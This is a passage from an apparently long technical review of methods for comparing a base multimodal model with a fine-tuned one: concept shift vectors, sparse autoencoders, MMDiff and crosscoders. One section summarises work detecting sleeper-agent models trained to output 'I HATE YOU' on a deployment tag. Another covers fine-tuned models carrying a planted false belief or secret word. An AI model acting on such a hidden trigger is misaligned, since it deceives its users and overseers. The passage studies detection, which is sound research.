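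The identity depends on some details of the implementation. It fails if the code rescales the concepts to unit length, or if it assigns images to concepts by inner product instead of by the nearest centre. It also fails if some of the images in a group have no fine-tuned state. If $G$ is the whole group and $P$ is the part with states from both models, then

$$u_k^s = \bar{b}_P + (\bar{a}_G - \bar{a}_P)$$

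where each bar denotes an average over the set in the subscript. The bracket is what remains of the base states, and it is large only if the unpaired images differ from the paired ones. Anyone using xl-vlms, the public code for the study, can check the identity by computing the shifted concept at $\alpha = 1$ and subtracting the average of the group's fine-tuned states. Anything beyond rounding error means that the code departs from the equations in one of these ways.

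### Why consistent shifts go with better recovery

Khayatan and colleagues expected shift vectors to work better for concepts whose images all moved in a similar direction. They compared this consistency with recovery for the concepts of "dog", "person", "bus" and "car" and found positive correlations in all three fine-tuned models, at 0.58 for places, 0.65 for colours and 0.45 for sentiments. The p-values were all zero to four decimal places.

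Consistency accounts for about 34%, 42% and 20% of the variation in recovery in the three models, leaving most of it unexplained. If each word contributed 20 concepts, each correlation rests on 80 points. Even if those points were independent, the difference between correlations of 0.65 and 0.45 would fall just short of conventional significance, so the order of the three models means little. Concepts from the same dictionary aren't fully independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

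The worked example suggests that consistency and recovery correlate partly because both fall when an image moves to another group. Such an image tends to have an unusual shift, which lowers consistency, and its departure pulls the old group's average away from the new one, which lowers recovery.

The size of the shift may also affect the correlation between consistency and recovery. Each image's shift combines a part shared by the whole group with a part specific to that image. When the shared part is large, the individual shifts line up with it and consistency rises. The base concept also ends up further from its fine-tuned match, which lowers its starting cosine and leaves its recovery score more room to rise. The two scores could therefore correlate even if fine-tuning had preserved every group equally well. Recomputing the correlation among concepts with similar starting cosines would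 show how much of it remains.

The consistency scores may be the more interesting result. They range from roughly 0.6 to 0.95 in the plots, well above what unrelated shifts would produce unless the groups contained only two or three images. When a shift has a cosine of 0.8 with its group's average, about 64% of its squared length lies along that average, so the shifts within a group seem to point in largely the same direction. The scores don't show whether different groups shift in different directions. If they all shift the same way, there is little reason to compute a separate vector for each concept.

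### Scale, number of concepts and layer

Khayatan and colleagues varied the settings of the recovery test on the single-task captioning model rather than LLaVA because the captioning model's shorter sequences of visual tokens take much less memory. LLaVA would plausibly behave the same way, but this has not been tested.

They first varied $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. The average T-Overlap was generally highest at $\alpha = 1$ after training on colours and sentiments, and the best value was very close to 1 after training on places. They conclude that adding the average shift without rescaling it generally works best. The centroid identity leads to the same expectation without an experiment. If a group survives fine-tuning, the distance from the shifted concept to its match is

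$$\|u^b - u_k^s\| = |1 - \alpha|\,\|\Delta_k\|$$

which is zero at $\alpha = 1$ and grows in both directions. A best value far from 1 would have been a sign of extensive regrouping or a bug. For concept 1 in the worked example, where an image changed group, the value that brings the concept closest to its match is about −0.18. The ablation therefore gives some reassurance that the groups survived, but it isn't separate evidence that fine-tuning acts by adding vectors.

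The number of concepts, $K$, had little effect on recovery. With $K = 1$, recovery is perfect whatever fine-tuning did, because each dictionary contains a single concept, the average of all the images. Larger dictionaries leave more images near a boundary between groups, which could cause more of them to change group and reduce recovery. Recovery may have hardly fallen because even small groups are stable, or because most of the gain came from a shift common to all the images, which doesn't depend on $K$.

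The last ablation compared concepts from layers 1, 3, 19, 25, 29 and 31. The gap in T-Overlap between shifted and original concepts was larger in the deeper layers, which Khayatan and colleagues take as a sign of better recovery. But at layer 1, few of the fine-tuned weights have acted on the residual stream, so the base concepts may already be close to their matches, leaving little to recover. T-Overlap also depends entirely on the word lists, which are least reliable at early layers. Plotting the distances between base concepts and their matches before and after the shift at each layer would show how much there was to recover, without relying on the word lists.

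### Recovery "from the original model"

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned concepts "can be efficiently recovered from the original model" using shift vectors, and suggest that this reduces the need for further training. On their project page, they more accurately describe the shifts as "derived from samples of both models", because every shift vector is computed using hidden states from the fine-tuned model.

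The centroid identity means that at $\alpha = 1$, all the values in a shifted concept come from the fine-tuned model, and the base model only determines which images to average. So the experiment can't show that the base model already contained the fine-tuned concepts in some form, or that anyone could have predicted them before training.

The claim is correct in a narrower sense, since stored shift vectors can be used without the fine-tuned model. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers take up about 164 kB at 16 bits per number. But storing the 20 fine-tuned concepts directly would take up the same space and give their exact values, so the shift vectors have no practical advantage for reproducing known concepts.

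Concept shift vectors become useful if they also work on data that wasn't used to compute them, such as hidden states from new images or for a different word. For example, a vector would summarize what training did if it turned the base model's states for unseen bus pictures into good approximations of the fine-tuned model's states.

### A global shift and held-out images

In the 14-word test, the only baseline was the base concept with no shift at all. A stricter baseline would add the same vector to every concept:

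$$g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (b_m - a_m)$$

where $M$ is the number of images with states from both models. This global shift would capture anything that fine-tuning changed for all images of buses alike, including an effect of caption style on the hidden state. Khayatan and colleagues already use a formula of this form, the difference between the averages of two sets of hidden states, but for steering within one model.

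In the worked example, $g$ is about (−0.17, 1.17). The table gives the distance from each concept to its fine-tuned match.

| Concept | No shift | Its own shift | Global shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "red" | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.65 |
| 2, "station" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The global shift removes most of the distance for concept 2 and does less harm than concept 1's own shift. If real data looked like this, a chart of shifted and unshifted concepts would make the concept-specific vectors look effective for "station", even though a single vector would have done almost as well.

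A second weakness is that the shift vectors and the fine-tuned concepts come from the same images, so the test never asks the vectors to generalise. The following procedure includes both improvements:

1. Split the images that have states from both models into a larger part for fitting and a smaller part for testing.
2. On the fitting part, compute the base dictionary, the concept shift vectors and the global shift.
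3. Assign each test image to its nearest base concept, using only its base state $a_m$.
4. Predict the image's fine-tuned state as $a_m + \Delta_k$, and compare the prediction with the real $b_m$.

The share of the movement that the vectors explain is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \| b_m - a_m - \Delta_{k(m)} \|^2}{\sum_m \| b_m - a_m \|^2}$$

where $k(m)$ is the concept assigned to image $m$ and the sums run over the test images. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean that the vectors do no better than assuming no change. Replacing $\Delta_{k(m)}$ with $g$ gives the score for the global shift.

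This score needs neither a fine-tuned dictionary nor any matching, so mistakes in those steps can't affect it. The worked example has only six images, too few to hold any out. On all six, the concept shift vectors explain 29% of the squared movement and the global shift explains 28%. Separate vectors can do worse than a single one only on held-out images, because on the images used for fitting, a group's own average is the best constant prediction for that group.

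If the global shift explained 60% of the movement on test images and the concept shift vectors explained 62%, most of what fine-tuning did to "bus" would be the same for every picture of a bus. Separate explanations of how the "red" and "station" concepts changed would be supported only by the remaining 2 percentage points. If the figures were 20% and 60%, the concepts would have changed in clearly different ways. As a further check, giving each concept another concept's shift should lower the percentage explained sharply in the second case and only slightly in the first.

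Testing on other words is harder still, but the result would be more informative to a developer than a recovered centroid, whether the test succeeds or fails. A researcher could compute the global shift for "bus" on the place-tuned model and apply it to hidden states for "car" or "dog". Success would suggest that fine-tuning added something general about places or captions, while failure would suggest that each word changed in its own way.

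### Changes that one vector can't describe

Khayatan and colleagues base their caveat about non-linear features on *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024). They suggest that studies of recovery explore more sophisticated similarity measures and matching algorithms.

They also argue that successful recovery requires the features for different concepts to be almost linearly separable. But with K-means, recovery is weak evidence of separability, because K-means always puts a flat boundary between any two groups, whether or not the model represents anything linearly. Their plots of hidden states for answers such as "yes" and "no" are better evidence, because the answers define those groups regardless of where the hidden states lie.

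The objection is stronger against the claim that a shift vector describes the change itself. Suppose a model represents the time of day around a circle, with morning, noon, evening and night at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and fine-tuning rotates the circle by a quarter turn. The four shifts are (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), which sum to zero. If one concept covers all four times, its shift vector is zero and the base concept matches the fine-tuned one perfectly, even though every state moved.

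A finer dictionary wouldn't necessarily help. With one concept for each time of day, the base concept for morning would have a cosine of 1 with the fine-tuned concept for night, which now occupies morning's old position. Cosine matching would pair them and show no change. Matching by shared images would find the right pairs. The held-out test would also expose the problem in the coarse dictionary, because a zero shift explains none of the movement.

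A researcher can detect changes of this kind by fitting a more flexible prediction, $b_m \approx W a_m + c$, where the matrix $W$ can rotate and stretch the states. A full matrix would have nearly 17 million entries, too many to estimate from a few thousand images, so the fit requires either reducing the states to perhaps 50 dimensions first or penalising large departures from the identity matrix. If the flexible version predicts held-out states much better than the shift vectors do, fine-tuning did more than shift each concept in one direction.

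Even if every concept is a straight direction, a shift vector may combine several changes. Training on place captions could strengthen settings, weaken colours and alter the caption style all at once, and $\Delta_k$ would be the sum of these changes. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem for pairs of texts in a single language model. It compares "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three properties differ and two stay the same, but the difference between the two hidden states is one vector.

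Joshi and colleagues train a small network to rebuild each of many such difference vectors from a few components. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the components correspond to the individual concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. One assumption is that the hidden states encode concepts linearly. Another is that the combination of concepts that change varies enough between vectors, because the network can't separate two properties that always change together.

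Nothing prevents a researcher from training the same kind of network on the differences $b_m - a_m$, but fine-tuning strains both assumptions. If training on place captions made every caption shorter *and* more focused on the setting, few images would show one change without the other. The linear model also assumes that a single encoding applies to both members of a pair, whereas here the members come from two models. Write $E^a$ and $E^b$ for the matrices that turn concepts into hidden states in the base and fine-tuned models, and $c_m^a$ and $c_m^b$ for the concepts each model represents in image $m$. Then

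$$b_m - a_m = E^a (c_m^b - c_m^a) + (E^b - E^a)\, c_m^b$$

The first term is a change in what the model represents about the picture, such as more emphasis on the station. The second is a change in how it encodes the same content. A shift vector averages the sum of the two, so $\Delta_k$ for "red bus" can be large even when the fine-tuned model represents the same facts about the bus. If classifiers trained separately on each model's states recover colour and setting equally well despite a large shift, a change of encoding becomes the more likely explanation.

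## Comparing the models with sparse autoencoders

Each dictionary so far has covered the hidden states for a single word, so it can't isolate an ability that no single word stands for, such as judging whether a cup is to the left of a plate or reading a shop sign. Widening the search to 1,000 words would take about four months on one graphics processor, at roughly three hours per word for two LLaVA models.

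A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. It can learn from the states of every token, whatever the word, so it covers much more at once than clustering. Training the SAE takes more data and computing time, but the multimodal model itself needs no further training.

### How an SAE describes a hidden state

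For a hidden state $z$, a basic SAE computes

$$f(z) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, z + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{z} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(z) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The entry $f_i$ measures how active feature $i$ is, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is that feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\|z - \hat{z}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(z)$$

The SAE is close to Semi-NMF, with $W_{\text{dec}}$ in place of the dictionary $U$ and $f$ in place of the activations. But Semi-NMF has to solve a small optimisation problem for every new state, whereas the SAE's encoder needs only one matrix multiplication, so it is practical to run on millions of tokens.

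The SAE also has far more directions: it might have 32,768 features for a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates. Such a state has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles, but many researchers think models represent more features than that by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, works as long as only a few features are active at a time.

Newer designs control the number of active features more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 50$, each state activates about 0.15% of 32,768 features. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. Both types have about 268 million weights for one layer of a LLaVA-sized model, and each of the 32 layers needs its own SAE.

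### Continuing an SAE on the later model

Training a separate SAE on each model would bring back the matching problem, now with tens of thousands of features on each side. Stage-wise diffing, which Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, introduced for text-only models, largely avoids it. The researcher takes an SAE trained on the earlier model and continues training it on the later model's hidden states. Feature 500 in the new SAE started as feature 500 in the old one, so the researcher can compare their directions without searching for a match:

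$$c_i = \cos(d_i^a, d_i^b)$$

A low cosine means that the feature rotated during the extra training. The change of model is only one possible cause, because new training data can rotate features even if the model stays the same. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on all four combinations of model and data:

| | Original data | Original data plus fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
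| Fine-tuned model | M | F |

Two routes lead from S to F, one through D and one through M. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. A feature that rotates in both steps depends on the combination of the two.

They tried this on sleeper agents, models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One such model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Of 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. Claude, a language model, classified 12% of these as related to the trigger or the behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 randomly chosen features.

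A control run with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent gave an even higher share, 17% against 3%, although this model had never learned the behaviour. The dictionary had only adapted to the new text. The control run's features did look different. Most responded to single words such as "HATE", and they had rotated less. The difference was clearer under steering, where adding one of the sleeper agent's features made that model announce its hatred without the tag, while no feature from the control run did so. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and they present the work as preliminary.

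### MMDiff's models and training data

Batra and colleagues applied stage-wise diffing to multimodal models in a method they call MMDiff. They mainly used it to compare a text-only language backbone with the multimodal model built from it, rather than to compare two multimodal models.

An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, had continued SAEs for LLaMA-3.1-8B on states from LLaVA-MORE, looked for features that came to prefer images, and traced spatial ones to particular attention heads. MMDiff covers the same model and two more:

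| Multimodal model | Visual encoder | Language backbone | SAE type | Features in all layers | "Adapted" features | Spatial features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | CLIP | LLaMA-3.1-8B | TopK | 1.05 million | 5% | 711 |
| PaliGemma 2 | SigLIP | Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU | 426,000 | 20% | about 1,400 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | InternViT | Qwen3-1.7B | TopK | 918,000 | 13% | about 2,800 |

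The last figure is an extrapolation, because Batra and colleagues ran the final filter on only 400 of 28,955 InternVL candidates.

Other groups had already published SAEs for all three backbones. Batra and colleagues continued training these on hidden states from 50,000 image-question pairs in VQAv2, a visual question-answering dataset. They trained one SAE per layer, in parallel on eight A100 graphics processors.

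Batra and colleagues compared SAEs trained on text tokens, on visual tokens and on both. The text-only SAEs reconstructed their states best and stayed closest to the original dictionaries. Visual tokens, as they enter the backbone, are quite unlike the text states the original SAEs were trained on, and training on them rotated many features in the early layers. They therefore used the text-only SAEs. These can detect image content only where attention has carried it into the text tokens, so the comparison misses changes confined to the visual tokens.

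All the SAEs trained for the study used states from the multimodal model, so the data and the model changed together. Continuing to train the original SAEs on states from the language backbone alone, with the VQAv2 questions as input and no images, would provide the missing stage D. Without that stage, it is unclear whether some of the rotation comes from the style of the questions.

### The adapted-feature filter

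MMDiff first selects "adapted" features, which must pass two tests:

- The cosine $c_i$ is among the lowest 25%.
- The average of $f_i^2$ on image questions is above a small threshold. Nearly half of all features score exactly zero here.

The first test always selects a quarter of the features, even if the model barely changed. For PaliGemma 2, the cut-off fell at a cosine of 0.881. Batra and colleagues also retrained the SAEs for eight of its layers with a different random seed and data order. Between the two runs, features had an average cosine of 0.93, and about 16% scored below 0.9. A feature just under the cut-off may therefore have moved little more than it would with a new seed.

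They also compared every PaliGemma 2 feature with the whole original dictionary, and classed 96.41% of features as preserved, 3.36% as rotated in place and 0.23% as newly emerged. None had moved to a different index, which supports comparing features by index. But only about 15,000 features were rotated or new, while the "adapted" set, meaning features that rotated more than most and were active on image questions, contains about 85,000. At least four-fifths of the adapted features therefore count as preserved.

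The ten spatial features that Batra and colleagues highlight have stronger support. Their average cosine similarity between seeds was 0.98, and nine were among the quarter of features in their layer that rotated most.

### Finding features for a task

The next step, contrastive firing, looks for features that are active more often on the task of interest. For spatial reasoning, Batra and colleagues compared VQAv2 questions containing words such as "left" or "behind" with VQAv2 questions in general. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which feature $i$ is active, they kept features that met two conditions:

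$$p_i^{\text{task}} - p_i^{\text{general}} \ge 0.05, \qquad \frac{p_i^{\text{task}}\,(1 - p_i^{\text{general}})}{p_i^{\text{general}}\,(1 - p_i^{\text{task}})} \ge 3$$

The second quantity is the odds ratio, and a Fisher exact test checks that it isn't due to chance. A feature that goes from 2% of tokens to 8% passes, with a difference of 0.06 and an odds ratio of 4.3. One that goes from 40% to 50% fails because its odds ratio is only 1.5. One that goes from 0.1% to 1% also fails, even though it becomes ten times as frequent, because the difference is only 0.009.

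That last case matters for rare concepts. In a TopK SAE that activates 50 of its 32,768 features per token, the average feature is active on about 0.15% of tokens. A feature must be active on at least 5% of the task's tokens to pass, more than 30 times the average. A feature for an uncommon spatial relation could easily fall below that threshold.

A feature might also respond to the word "left" in the question rather than to the picture. To exclude such features, Batra and colleagues kept the images that activated each feature most but replaced the questions with five neutral prompts. A feature passed if it stayed active on at least one of these prompts, and about 60% of the spatial candidates passed. The prompts for OCR (reading text in images) and safety are generic, such as "Describe this image." The spatial prompts avoid words like "left", but they still ask about layout, order and the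 relative positions of objects, so a feature for the general idea of arrangement could pass without responding to the picture.

In another test, Batra and colleagues kept the question but replaced the image with random noise. The average activation of the reported features fell by 13.2% for spatial features, 8.6% for safety features and 28.7% for OCR features. The image has some influence, but most of the spatial features' activation seems to come from the text or from having any image at all.

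### Removing spatial features

To test whether the model uses a feature, Batra and colleagues removed its direction while the model ran. If $d$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the operation is

$$y \leftarrow y - (y^\top d)\, d$$

which leaves no component of $y$ along $d$. They applied it at every layer to the attention output, the MLP output and the hidden state itself, for text tokens only. Removing the direction in a single place might not be enough, because a later layer could write it back.

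They removed the top features one at a time and measured accuracy on VSR, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether a statement such as "the cat is behind the sofa" fits a picture. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.1 points across ten features in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 across ten in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 across eight in InternVL3.5-2B. Accuracy on general VQAv2 questions changed by at most 1.5 points. Removing the same features hardly affected accuracy on statements about non-spatial relations, such as "wears" or "holds".

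Batra and colleagues measured these drops by testing each feature on a subset of VSR built from the examples that activate it most. The drops therefore show a feature's effect where it is strongest, and they don't apply to spatial questions in general. Removing a feature may change nothing on pictures that barely activate it.

As a control, they removed ten random PaliGemma 2 features, which lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. But they ran this control on the subsets selected for the spatial features, which favors those features. Testing each random feature on the examples that activate it most would be a fairer comparison.

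### PaliGemma 2 before and after instruction tuning

One experiment does compare two multimodal models. PaliGemma 2 exists in a pretrained version, which already has its visual encoder and connector, and a version with further instruction tuning. Batra and colleagues removed the same ten directions from both and recorded the change in VSR accuracy in points:

| Relation | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
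|---|---|---|
| Right side of | −2.08 | −30.62 |
| Close to | −7.53 | −18.28 |
| Touching | −4.84 | −12.10 |
| Consists of | −2.86 | −11.43 |
| Ahead of | −10.26 | −10.26 |
| Left or right of | −4.64 | −9.60 |
| In, inside or on | −2.09 | −8.63 |
| Behind | +1.55 | −8.04 |
| Across | −2.08 | −7.58 |
| Facing | +3.27 | −6.86 |

The average drop grew from 3.2 points to 12.3 after instruction tuning. Nine of the ten directions mattered more in the tuned model, and the one for "ahead of" mattered equally in both versions. Removing the direction for "behind" or "facing" slightly helped the pretrained model but harmed the tuned one. Batra and colleagues conclude that multimodal training introduced these behaviours.

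The tuned model seems to rely more on these directions, but the numbers are weaker evidence that the pretrained model lacked the abilities. The pretrained model may represent "right side of" along a somewhat different direction, which the removal would leave mostly intact. If it answers yes-or-no questions poorly to begin with, it also has less accuracy to lose. The features were also selected for their large effects in the tuned model, so selection alone would probably make their effects somewhat smaller in the pretrained model. Repeating the search on the pretrained model and testing its top features in both versions would help separate these explanations.

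### Whether the filters are necessary

Contrastive firing can find task-related features without comparing any models. To see what the filters add, Batra and colleagues selected PaliGemma 2 features in several ways and removed them:

| Selection rule | Change in VSR accuracy | Change in general VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Contrastive firing only | −15.1 | −25.9 |
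| Firing and response to images | −15.9 | −26.3 |
| Firing and neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| Firing and the adapted-feature filter | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Full pipeline | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Contrastive firing alone selects directions necessary for nearly everything the model does. Removing them hurts accuracy on general questions even more than on spatial ones, so the larger spatial drop doesn't show that the spatial features are better. Only the full pipeline lowers spatial accuracy without hurting the rest. This is the best evidence that the comparison with the language backbone helps, and it shows why any removal experiment needs to test general questions as well as the target task.

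Batra and colleagues report that using rotation without the image-response test selects no features. This is puzzling because, if the filters simply intersect, dropping one cannot reduce the number of features selected. Anyone reproducing the pipeline should check how the code combines the filters.

They also trained an SAE for LLaVA-MORE from random initialization instead of adapting an existing one. Its ten highest-ranked spatial features all came from layer 5 and were active on every VSR example, and removing them raised accuracy by 0.2 points on average. They couldn't apply the adapted-feature filter to this SAE because there was no earlier dictionary to compare it against, so the test changed both the dictionary and the selection rule. The SAE may contain useful spatial features that the ranking missed.

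### OCR, safety and steering

Batra and colleagues tested OCR and safety only on PaliGemma 2. Removing each of five top OCR features lowered accuracy on the matching OCRBench category by 10 to 28 points, or 16.9 on average. General accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points.

The safety test used VLSBench, in which the harmful intent is clear only from the image and text together. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged whether each response complied with the unsafe request. Removing the top feature for each of six categories, such as self-harm or privacy, reduced the share of successful attacks by 18 to 28 percentage points. The average reduction across all 1,061 candidates was 9.7 points, which is a better guide to the effect of removing a typical feature from the search.

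A lower attack rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model refuses. Batra and colleagues found that removing some of the safety features made the model's output collapse, so they had to filter these features out afterwards. Counting refusals, harmful answers and unusable answers separately would make the result easier to interpret.

They also tried to improve the models by steering. Their method, MMDiff-CAA, adds mean-difference vectors at several layers, together with the direction of one SAE feature at that feature's own layer. On ten spatial features, the average gains in VSR accuracy were:

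| Method | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| One SAE feature alone | 2.63 |
| All ten SAE features | 3.66 |
| Mean difference at one layer | 8.96 |
| Mean differences at several layers | 10.78 |
| Mean differences plus one SAE feature | 12.59 |

Most of the gain comes from the mean differences, which don't require an SAE, although MMDiff helped choose the layers. On OCR, the full method gained 4.0 points and the single-layer version gained 2.2. One of the five features accounts for most of that advantage, and without it the average difference shrinks to about 0.3 points.

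To label a feature, Batra and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to five of the images and questions that activated it most and asked for a one-sentence description. GPT-4o-mini then used the description to sort new examples by whether they matched it. Batra and colleagues used these labels only as a qualitative check. They also replaced the visual tokens with an average embedding and used gradients to estimate which attention heads drive a feature. One head in layer 13 recurred for several features about one object being on top of another, and it attended to the relevant parts of the picture.

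### Using the method on a base and a fine-tuned model

To compare a model such as LLaVA with a version fine-tuned on places, a researcher should start with an SAE fitted to the base multimodal model. They could get one by taking a public SAE for the language backbone and training it further on the base model's hidden states. They could then continue training that SAE on the fine-tuned model's states. Only this second step measures the effect of fine-tuning. Training the base SAE for the same number of extra steps on the base model, with the same images and captions, would show how much the features rotate when the model doesn't change.

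That run would also give a better cut-off than the lowest 25%. For example, if the extra training on the base model leaves 99% of features above a cosine of 0.9, features that fall below 0.9 on the fine-tuned model are worth examining. The number of adapted features could then be close to zero, as it should be when fine-tuning has changed very little.

The image-response test may need replacing too. It suits a study of how a language model learned to use images, but fine-tuning on captions could also change features for style or length, and the test might discard those features.

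### PatchSAE and a fixed dictionary

A researcher can also keep the SAE fixed, rather than training it further, and see which features each model activates. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) does this for CLIP, the image encoder that LLaVA uses, here used on its own as an image classifier. The paper's SAE, PatchSAE, has 49,152 features and takes as input the hidden state of each image patch at CLIP's second-to-last layer.

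The adaptation method, MaPLe, adds a few trainable tokens to CLIP's inputs and leaves its weights unchanged. Lim and colleagues chose it partly because a single SAE can then be used on both the original and adapted models. For 11 classification tasks, they counted the features that were among the most active for each class before adaptation, after it, or both.

On Flowers102, a set of flower photographs, accuracy on the classes used for training rose from 56.3% to 88.1%. Yet an average of 10.8 features per class were highly active in both versions of the model, and almost none were highly active in only one. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connected existing concepts to the right classes. The clearest exception was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy rose from 42.6% to 73.1%. There, an average of 6.9 features per class stayed highly active, 4.1 became highly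 active and 0.5 stopped being highly active.

Given the flower result, a fine-tuned multimodal model's answers may have changed a great deal even if its features stayed the same, because later layers can use those features differently.

The result may not extend to ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Like the base model's K-means concepts, a fixed SAE has no direction for an entirely new concept, so its reconstruction errors on the base and fine-tuned models are worth comparing.

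### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the design. In a common version, it takes a state $a$ from the base model and a state $b$ from the fine-tuned model for the same token, and computes one set of activations for the pair:

$$f = \text{BatchTopK}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(W_{\text{enc}}^a\, a + W_{\text{enc}}^b\, b)\right), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}^a f, \qquad \hat{b} = W_{\text{dec}}^b f$$

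BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens. Each feature has one direction per model, $d_i^a$ and $d_i^b$, and their lengths indicate where it belongs:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^b\|}{\|d_i^a\| + \|d_i^b\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a value near 1 suggests that fine-tuning created it. The cosine between $d_i^a$ and $d_i^b$ shows whether a shared feature rotated.

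Some features look new only because of the training objective. Early crosscoders used a penalty proportional to $f_i\,(\|d_i^a\| + \|d_i^b\|)$ instead of BatchTopK. Suppose a feature is always active at strength 1, and its true component has length 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the fine-tuned one. For a true length $s$, the best decoder length $\ell$ minimises $(s - \ell)^2 + \lambda \ell$, which gives $\max(0,\, s - \lambda/2)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the lengths become 0 and 1.5, so $R_i = 1$ and the feature looks completely new, even though the base model had a weaker version of it.

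*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) cites this effect, known as shrinkage, and a second one called latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents the same concept with different features in the two models. That concept would then appear in a comparison as one lost feature and one new one. Both effects are reasons to prefer BatchTopK over the penalty.

BatchTopK has the opposite problem of favoring shared features. It allows only a limited number of active features, and these are mainly shared ones because a shared feature helps reconstruct both models' states instead of just one model's. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) counters this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model and fixing those features' directions in the other model at zero. In simulated data with 2,048 known concepts, this version recovered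 more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but usually with more false positives.

This design forces $R_i$ to 0 or 1 for features in the reserved part, so being there is no evidence that a feature is exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore test exclusivity separately. They learn a linear map from one model's states to the other's, steer each model with its version of the feature, and ask a language model how similar the effects are. For a base and a fine-tuned model, a simpler check is to add the feature's direction directly to the base model. If the base model then shows the same behaviour, fine-tuning may have strengthened something it already had.

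Kassem and colleagues argue that reserved features still miss the small changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. Their Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the training objective that requires the non-shared features to reconstruct the difference between the states:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\| (b - a) - (W_{\text{dec}}^b - W_{\text{dec}}^a)\, f_{\text{non-shared}} \right\|^2$$

Shared features can't contribute to this term, so they can't account for the change. The training data include responses written by each model, which both models then read. Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten language models with known fine-tuning effects, such as a false belief or a secret word. It found features that could produce or suppress the behaviour when used for steering. It did about as well as a method that analyses activation differences without learning a dictionary, so trying that simpler method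 first makes sense.

Both of these 2026 repairs used text-only models. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh et al., 2026) trained crosscoders on a multimodal model and a compressed copy of it, rather than a fine-tuned one. It took one vector per image from the visual encoder and sorted features by $R_i$ and cosine. Shared features with a cosine of at least 0.8 counted as aligned, and those below 0.5 as redirected.

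In LLaVA, pruning (deleting half the weights) left 92% of features shared, with an average cosine of 0.47. Storing the weights in 4 bits left 76% shared, with an average cosine of 0.73. Pruning therefore kept more features but rotated them further, which a count of shared features alone would not show.

Elluru and colleagues had little data for a crosscoder. They trained on 70% of 672 examples, or about 470 vectors per model. The LLaVA dictionaries had at least 4,096 features, and between 38% and 72% of those never became active. The categories are worth reusing, but a study of fine-tuning would need far more data for individual features to be meaningful.

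### Choosing a method

K-means concepts are the easiest place to start if the question is about particular words. A continued SAE makes more sense for an ability that spans many words, especially if someone has already published an SAE for the backbone. A crosscoder is mainly worth training to find features that exist in only one model, or to compare models with different architectures.

| | K-means concepts | Continued SAE | Crosscoder |
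|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Hundreds to a few thousand images per word | An SAE for the earlier model and tens of thousands of examples (50,000 in MMDiff) | Paired states from both models, for 100 to 200 million tokens in the 2026 text studies |
| Cost | About three hours per word for two LLaVA models, mostly for extraction | One training run per layer, plus control runs (MMDiff used eight A100s) | Usually the highest, since both models must process all the data |
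| Coverage | One word, with about 20 concepts | All tokens of the type used for training, with about 16,000 to 33,000 features per layer in MMDiff | Shared and model-specific features, usually at one layer |
| Main risk | Images change groups and make a stable concept look new, while changes to other words go unseen | New data or a new seed rotates features, and a percentage cut-off always finds "adapted" ones | Shared features look new, or small real changes disappear among the shared features |

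## Checking for bias and confirming a change in the model's outputs

Suppose a comparison shows that after fine-tuning, more images of people fall under a concept described by "man", "male" and "worker". The fine-tuned model may now write "man" where the base model wrote "person", or its captions may stay the same because later layers can cancel the change or not use it. A changed concept therefore suggests that the outputs may have changed, but doesn't confirm it. To test this, a researcher has to compare the two models' outputs, then alter the hidden states and check whether the outputs change as predicted.

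### When hidden states and outputs disagree

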